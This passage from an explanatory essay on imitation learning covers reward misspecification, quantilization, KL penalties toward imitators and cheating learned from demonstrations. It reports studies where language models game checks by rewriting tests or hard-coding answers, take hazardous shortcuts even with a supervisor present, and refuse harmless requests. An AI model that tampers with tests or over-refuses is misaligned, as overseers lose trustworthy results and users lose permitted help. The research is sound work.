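A perfectly accurate model of a person would only let a machine act as that person does. To do better, the machine also needs a model of the person's mistakes, to determine what to keep and what to discard. Ordinary machine learning can't supply this by improving predictions that are already perfect. Christiano adds that people aren't rational agents with some random noise on top. The most principled account of what the human brain optimises might be reproductive success, which isn't what anyone means by a person's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly argue that simplicity can't separate preferences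 from biases.

Asking people what they want, or having them rank outcomes as in T-REX, adds nothing to the table, which already contains the person's answers to every possible question. Treating those answers as more reliable than the person's actions is an assumption about which behaviour to trust. It is often a sensible one, since people can recognise a good game of chess that they couldn't play, but the table doesn't establish it.

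Christiano accepts that a simple model of errors can be good enough for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another. The chess results fit this. He doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company, where the consequences spread well beyond the task. He thinks progress in cognitive science might help, but is more likely to show that the question was badly defined.

A reader of his post suggests that when a person's preference is unclear, the machine could protect the person's ability to decide for themselves, even if this satisfies their preferences less well. The rug robot, for example, might stop at the edge and ask. This avoids some guesses about what the person wants, but someone still has to define when a preference is unclear and what counts as leaving the decision to the person.

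An imitator can also improve on a demonstrator without knowing the full reward. The robot that beats expert C doesn't need to know how the owner weighs time against the rug, because it does better on both. This works only when the improvement involves no trade-off. A city planner who shortens everyone's journey by demolishing a street has to know how much the street mattered, and people's past behaviour may not show that.

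## Does imitation avoid reward misspecification?

Methods that outperform their demonstrators all optimise an objective, such as a learned reward or a set of features with assumed signs, and that objective can be wrong. Plain copying gives up the chance to outperform the demonstrator, but it seems to avoid reward misspecification, the problem that led people to use demonstrations.

### Why a clone has no reward to exploit

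In the rug example, the designer's steps-only reward gives crossing the best return (−2 against −4), so a robot that optimises it earns a true return of −12. A clone of expert B earns −4.8 whatever reward the designer wrote, because the cloning loss doesn't contain a reward.

Cloning optimises a loss for which the best possible policy is the expert's own. With enough data and a suitable policy class, more optimisation therefore brings the robot closer to behaviour that someone has already seen. The best policy for a reward, however, may be one that nobody has demonstrated or imagined, and a wrong reward causes harm when an optimiser searches for such policies.

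Some errors in a reward are harmless until the environment changes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) counts a reward as misspecified only if it fails to preserve the true order of preference. By this standard, a rug penalty of 3 becomes misspecified only when the detour grows to 8 steps. A designer could test this reward thoroughly in the original room and find nothing wrong.

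### Evidence on optimising a proxy

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes how Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the growth in damage as a proxy reward is optimised further. Gao and colleagues built a "real" reward and a simpler proxy that agreed closely with it on the outputs of a starting policy. They then optimised the proxy, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy to measure the amount of optimisation. The real reward followed a roughly quadratic curve that eventually turned downwards. The proxy became less accurate as the policy moved away from its starting point.

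A paper by Pan and colleagues from the same year is a standard reference for the claim that more capable models find more loopholes. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues cite it in *Countdown-Code* (2026), along with newer evidence from ImpossibleBench (2025). Every task in that benchmark is impossible to pass honestly, so any pass is direct evidence of cheating. Leading models' cheating rates reached 76% on realistic versions of the tasks.

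In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned small grid worlds into text and had language models act in them. Each world has an observed reward and a hidden one that measures what the designer wanted. In one, a shortcut runs through a hazardous area, and a supervisor is sometimes present. The models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the observed reward and 13.39 on the hidden one, out of a maximum of about 40 for each.

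These models had no training on the tasks, and the prompts didn't explain the goal, so confusion could explain part of the gap. In a boat-racing world, telling one model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96. Another model scored 48.42 without that instruction. Confusion can also produce a good score. In a test of whether an agent resists being shut down, a model did very well because it mistook the shutdown tile for an item to collect and walked into it.

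The reinforcement-learning experiments are better evidence about optimisation. Çağatan and Zhao trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters directly on the observed reward. The observed reward rose, but the hidden reward didn't improve and sometimes fell. Larger models, finer credit for individual actions and prompts that encouraged exploration didn't solve the problem. The models started out competent enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and settled on it before discovering a safer one.

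Methods that skip the separate reward model are also vulnerable to over-optimisation. Çağatan and Zhao cite work by Rafailov and colleagues that found a similar problem with direct preference optimisation. A clone is protected because it is trained to match the expert's behaviour, and merely lacking a reward network would not be enough.

### Between copying and optimising

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization as a compromise between copying, which may be safe but limited, and optimising, which may be powerful but risky. A $q$-quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by a proxy reward and then samples from the top fraction $q$. With $q=1$ it copies the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches 0 it gets closer to always choosing the demonstrated action with the highest proxy reward. An "action" here can be a whole episode or policy.

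Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ in the demonstrations and $Q_q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. Keeping only the top fraction $q$ means discarding the rest and rescaling what remains by $1/q$, so no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely:

$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Now let $c(a)$ be a hidden cost that the proxy leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over actions gives

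$$\sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

The expected hidden cost is therefore at most $1/q$ times that of the demonstrations, even if nobody knows what the hidden cost is. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives the example of a 0.1-quantilizer, which has an expected cost at most ten times that of its base distribution.

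The crossings rank highest on data set B when the proxy is fewest steps. They are a tenth of the data, so they make up a fifth of the top half and all of the top tenth.

| Fraction kept, $q$ | Rug crossings | Expected rug cost | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | −4.8 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 2 | −5.6 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 10 | −12 |

The rug cost equals the bound in every row. Quantilizing only makes things worse on this data set, because the episodes that score highest on the proxy are the bad ones.

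It does better when the demonstrations contain faults that the proxy can detect. For example, out of every 1,000 episodes, an expert might cross the rug in 10, take the direct detour in 490 and wander for 8 steps in the other 500. A clone of this expert has an average true return of −6.08. With $q=0.5$ the wandering disappears, crossings rise to 2% of episodes, and the average improves to −4.16. With $q=0.1$ crossings reach 10% and the average drops to −4.8, and with $q=0.01$ the robot always crosses. The true return rises and then falls as selection gets stricter, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment. An engineer who sees only the number of steps would see steady improvement, even at $q=0.01$, where the true return is lowest.

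Choosing $q$ therefore requires an assumption about the hidden cost. In Carey (2019), *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, the assumption is that the demonstrations' average hidden reward is at least $-k$. This expresses the idea that teachers may forget to mention something, but don't often get it wrong themselves. If $U$ is the proxy and hidden rewards are never positive, then

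$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[\text{true return}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U] - \frac{k}{q}$$

No other strategy has a better guarantee under these conditions. The result depends heavily on hidden rewards never being positive, or at least having a known upper limit. Without a limit, large hidden benefits in the demonstrations could cancel large hidden harms. Suppose going round has a hidden reward of $M$ and crossing has one of $-9M$. On data set B these average to zero, so a clone loses nothing. The 0.5-quantilizer crosses twice as often and averages $0.8M - 1.8M = -M$, which can be arbitrarily bad. Carey proves that if hidden rewards can be arbitrarily large in both directions, exact imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

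Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks, training each quantilizer to clone the demonstrations that scored highest on a proxy. In Hopper, the proxy was how far a one-legged robot leaned forwards, and an ordinary reinforcement learner made it lean forwards and fall over. In Mountain Car, the learner parked on a hill on the right instead of driving to the finish. Quantilizers did better than the ordinary learners on all three tasks. They did worse than plain cloning in Mountain Car and the pinball game, and clearly beat it only in Hopper with $q=0.01$. The pinball result is odd because that was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee. However, the quantilizers had to learn from a limited sample of human play, so they only approximated the distribution in the theorem.

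MIRI also acknowledges that quantilizers do badly when they face the same kind of decision repeatedly. If a robot quantilizes each decision separately, the $1/q$ factor compounds. With $q=0.5$ and ten decisions, some sequences of actions could become $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely as under the base distribution. Ranking whole policies avoids this, and *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops that approach for an unknown penalty in the reward. However, it requires a base distribution over policies, which is harder to get from demonstrations.

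### Optimising an inferred reward

A reward inferred from behaviour can include things the designer forgot to specify. But once an agent optimises it, its errors do the same damage as errors in a hand-written reward.

For example, an engineer might infer weights for steps and crossings from data set A and leave vases out of the list of features because the room had none. The inferred reward can be perfect for that room. In a house with a vase on the shortest path, the robot knocks it over to save a step. The same thing would happen if a designer wrote the reward by hand and forgot vases.

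Errors can come from the list of features, as here, or from a wrong behavioural model. In his doctoral thesis, Skalse (2025) notes that if the only goal is imitation, the inferred preferences needn't be the real ones as long as they help the learner imitate. Feature matching and GAIL work this way, since they stop when the learner matches the expert. The danger comes from using the inferred reward for more than imitation. T-REX, which is designed to outperform its demonstrations, scored far higher than the best of them in one Atari game and scored 0 in another.

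### Cheating learned from demonstrations

A cloned policy copies whatever behavior is in the demonstrations, which we have so far treated as trustworthy. If the demonstrators exploited a misspecified reward, the clone will copy their exploits.

Khalifa and colleagues studied this with an arithmetic game in which the player must combine a few numbers to reach a target, using each number once. A language model receives two files, one for its solution and one containing the test that checks it, and returns edited versions of both. It can solve the puzzle or rewrite the test so that any solution passes. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the arithmetic is right. The researchers can check the true reward exactly, but they never used it in the main training runs.

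Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 demonstrations from OpenAI's o4-mini and, following common practice, kept only the 15,599 that passed the test. Although o4-mini hadn't been asked to cheat, it sometimes rewrote the test when it couldn't find a solution, and about 1.2% of the remaining demonstrations were cheats. They fine-tuned smaller models on this data set and then trained them by reinforcement learning on the proxy.

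| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Cheating at the end |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | Little or none |
| Cloning, with 1.2% cheats in the data | Close to zero |
| The same cloning, then reinforcement learning | 96.3% |
| Cloning with the cheats removed, then reinforcement learning | Close to zero |

The last row is convincing evidence that the cheating demonstrations were responsible, because the reinforcement learning was identical. The demonstrations also affected how this model cheated. It almost always rewrote the test, as its teacher had done, while a smaller model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the target number to one it could reach.

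Results varied between models. Two of the eight models trained with reinforcement learning alone learned to cheat. Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to cheat even after cloning the contaminated data, and some smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time. The researchers also varied the share of cheats in a fixed set of 2,000 demonstrations for three small models. With 5% cheats, two of the models levelled off at cheating rates of about 19% and 40%, and with 10% or 20% cheats the same two reached 45% to 52%. The third reached about 80% at every share, but it did so sooner when the share was higher.

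The quantilizer bound implies that the filter, which kept 15,599 of roughly 16,000 demonstrations ($q\approx 0.975$), can have multiplied the share of cheats by at most about 1.03. Cheating was still rare after cloning, but reinforcement learning then made it about 80 times as common as in the data. The clone's cheating would have been hard to catch before reinforcement learning, because if a model cheats 1.2% of the time, a check of 100 answers has about a 30% chance of finding no cheating.

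The cheating also spread to other programming tasks. Among solutions to HumanEval problems that passed the visible tests, the share that involved cheating rose from 3% in the original Qwen2.5-7B to 38% after cloning and reinforcement learning. These models mostly cheated by writing the expected answers into their code, a different method from the one in the demonstrations. Another language model judged which solutions involved cheating, and it agreed reasonably well with human annotators.

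For *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues built a data set in which most of the demonstrations were deliberately collected examples of reward hacking. They found that learning to hack harmless tasks generalises to misaligned behaviour. Khalifa and colleagues point out that such a data set can't show how hacking arises in ordinary training, whereas their own 1.2% appeared without anyone intending it. Together, the two experiments suggest that demonstrations of cheating can teach something broader than a particular cheat, and that a small amount can be enough if reinforcement learning follows.

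Removing the cheats from the demonstrations before cloning led to a final true reward of about 0.78, higher than in any other condition. Prompts that forbade tampering stopped the cheating but also damaged honest performance, in one case reducing the true reward to zero. A penalty during reinforcement learning did less harm and only needed a program that detected edits to the files. To remove the cheats from the demonstrations, however, the researchers had to check every answer against the true reward. This was easy for arithmetic, but nobody has such a check for most tasks that people teach by demonstration.

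### Choosing whom to copy

A reward can influence a clone before training starts, through the choice of demonstrator. Suppose data set B came from ten people, nine of whom always go round the rug while the tenth always crosses it. A company wants its robot to learn from its most efficient employee, so it picks the fastest of the ten to give the demonstrations. The new data set contains only crossings. A clone trained on it copies the expert perfectly, so it has zero regret relative to that expert, but it earns −12 per episode.

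The designer's bad reward produced the same result, and a 0.1-quantilizer also produces it on data set B. The company used the same proxy to choose an expert. Since the training code contains no reward, someone who inspected only the code might conclude that reward misspecification was impossible.

Filtering demonstrations by a test suite, a customer rating or a language model's grades works in the same way, and so does choosing among trained clones with a biased proxy metric. Under the $1/q$ bound, a single filter that keeps the best 80% of demonstrations raises any hidden cost by at most 25%. The bounds for successive filters multiply, so five filters that each keep 80% can raise the cost to about three times its original level. The bound doesn't cover behaviour that the learner picks up later from a reward.

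Copying everybody would avoid these choices, but even a collection of everything people have recorded reflects what they found worth recording. It also includes behaviour that hardly anyone would want a robot to copy.

### Reading the reward back out of a model

Inverse reinforcement learning can also help find misspecification after training. A researcher can apply it to the behavior of a trained model, rather than a person, to infer the reward that shaped the model, including that reward's faults. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models trained on a learned model of human preferences.

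Let $\pi_0$ be the model before this training and $\pi_E$ the model after it. For each prompt, they mix one answer from $\pi_E$ with four from $\pi_0$ and train a separate network to give the $\pi_E$ answer the highest score. The ideal score is

$$R(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

This has the same form as the implicit reward in direct preference optimisation. Having it in a separate network lets the researchers use a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express the score as a sum of contributions from features such as repetition or hedging. They then supply a small set of answers known to be hacks and flag any feature that contributes unusually strongly to their scores.

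In tests with five known reward models, the rank correlation between the inferred and actual rewards was 0.81 to 0.89. New policies trained on the inferred rewards were hard to distinguish from the original policies, winning 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons. Training new policies is a stronger test than correlation, which can be high even when a reward fails under optimisation. It doesn't show that the inferred rewards would transfer to a different setting.

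The flagged features detected reward hacking better than the proxy reward did. Given one hacked and one ordinary answer, they ranked the hacked one as more suspicious 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the type of hacking, compared with 68% to 72% for the proxy reward. The types included padding answers and refusing harmless requests. Retraining with a penalty on the flagged features reduced the refusal rate for harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, and the model still refused harmful ones about as often as before.

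Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of hacking, so it is less useful for kinds of hacking that nobody has thought of. The formula also implies a limitation that matters for imitation. The score depends on how training changed the model, so a fault that is equally common before and after doesn't affect it. If $\pi_0$ learned to pad its answers from its demonstrations, and later training left this alone, the two probabilities cancel. In the arithmetic game, the method would detect the jump from 1.2% to 96% cheating but reveal little about the source of the original 1.2%, which would have to be found by looking at the demonstrations.

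### Staying close to an imitator

Developers who want more than imitation often optimise a reward while penalising the KL divergence from an imitative model. They hope the penalty makes it very unlikely that the system will do things the demonstrators would never do. Cohen and colleagues argue that the penalty is much less effective when the imitative model has only learned to predict the demonstrators than when it is their actual policy.

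Expert A never crosses the rug. A penalty for moving away from expert A's own policy would be infinite for any robot that might cross, so it would prevent crossing completely. Now replace expert A with an excellent clone that crosses one time in a million. With the steps-only reward and a weight of $\alpha$ on the KL penalty, the best policy has odds of crossing equal to

$$10^{-6} \times e^{2/\alpha}$$

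because crossing saves 2 steps. At $\alpha=1$ crossing remains extremely rare. At $\alpha=0.1$ the odds are 485 to 1, so the robot crosses 99.8% of the time. Its divergence from the clone is only about 13.8 (using natural logarithms), while its divergence from expert A is infinite. The clone was almost perfect as an imitator, with an average return within 0.00001 of expert A's. Its one error became serious only when something optimised against it.

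Even under a stricter limit, the divergence adds up over time. A limit of 0.01 per step allows a total of 100 over 10,000 steps, far more than 13.8.

Cohen and colleagues prove that more data would not rid an ideal learner of one-in-a-million errors, because there are always more of them in new situations. Their learner is Bayesian. It considers every computable explanation of the demonstrators' behaviour and gives each one a prior weight of $2^{-n}$, where $n$ is the length of its program in bits. For any explanation $\nu$ that fits the data, and some event that has never happened before, there is a second explanation under which people behave exactly as in $\nu$ until that event and afterwards do whatever maximises the proxy reward.

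Before the event, both programs make the same predictions, so no demonstration can favour one over the other. The second program is longer by $\Delta$ bits, enough to describe the reward, the event and a search for a good policy. If the reward and the event are simple to describe, $\Delta$ is small. The imitator therefore gives the second program about $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first. When the event occurs, an optimiser can switch to maximising the proxy while diverging from the imitator by a total of about $\Delta$ bits, even if no demonstrator would behave that way.

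More demonstrations help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never occurred before, and Cohen and colleagues show that this happens extremely slowly. They compare it to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous data sets.

The theorem shows that a policy with high proxy reward and low divergence exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it, and real networks are not ideal Bayesian learners. Cohen and colleagues tested the argument by fine-tuning a language model with reinforcement learning, using Mixtral-8x7B as the imitator. The optimiser did exploit the probability that the imitator still gave to simple behaviour. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and accept that it doesn't confirm every step of the theory. The reinforcement-learning stage in the arithmetic game is a clearer practical case of a rare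 behaviour becoming dominant, although the demonstrators in that game really had cheated.

### Is copying people safe?

These results are mostly about what happens when someone optimises after imitating. People who think about advanced AI also disagree about whether imitation would be safe if nobody optimised afterwards.

There is a good argument for learning to copy and then stopping. *When to use quantilization* considers an AI whose actions could have enormous effects for better or worse, many of which no reward would capture. Quantilizers and optimisers have no guarantee in this setting, but exact imitation keeps the hidden loss at the demonstrators' level, so the post calls imitation "theoretically safe". It suggests developing systems that imitate human reasoning, though it notes that such systems could think faster than people but not better.

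How reassuring the guarantee is depends on the demonstrators. A person who makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 tasks may be an acceptable employee, but exact copies of that person would make about 100 such mistakes over a million tasks. Because the copies are identical, something that triggers a mistake in one may trigger it in many at once.

Real imitators are also inexact, and small differences can matter a great deal. Suppose an athletic expert jumps over the rug in 2 steps without touching it. A robot with weaker legs that copies the jump lands on the rug, even if every command it sends to its legs matches the expert's. Its return is −12, when it could have gone around the rug for −4. A robot that can't do what the expert does often needs a different plan, but a cloning loss provides no incentive to find one.

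A network might imitate a planner by planning. A clone of expert A could produce its detours by weighing an internal rug penalty of 3 against the extra steps. In the original room it would behave exactly like a clone that uses the right penalty of 10. In the room with the 8-step detour it would cross the rug, because it would in effect be optimising a misspecified reward. Training on actions alone doesn't prevent this. Whether real networks imitate in this way depends on their internal workings, which an imitation score doesn't measure.

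Defenders of imitation can reply that these failures happen mainly in unfamiliar situations, and that an imitator could recognise such situations and ask for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda developed such an imitator in 2022, with formal bounds on its behaviour. Cohen and colleagues recommend using it instead of an ordinary predictive model, and describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

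A simplified version shows why asking helps. The imitator keeps every plausible explanation of the expert's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. It asks the expert with the remaining probability. If expert A goes round grey rugs under both of two plausible explanations, the robot goes round. If the rug is blue, and expert A is certain to cross it under one explanation and certain to go round under the other, both routes get a probability of zero and the robot asks. As long as the correct explanation is among those kept, the imitator is never more likely than the expert to take any action. An optimiser constrained to stay close to this imitator can't exploit a one-in-a-million error, because the imitator's probability of crossing is zero.

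The imitator needs an expert who is available when something new happens, so it can't learn from old recordings alone. It also needs a way to keep track of all the plausible explanations of the expert's behavior. Cohen and colleagues say the ideal version is intractable, so they couldn't test it in experiments. An approximation that dropped the correct explanation would lose the guarantee, and one that kept too many explanations would ask the expert for help too often.
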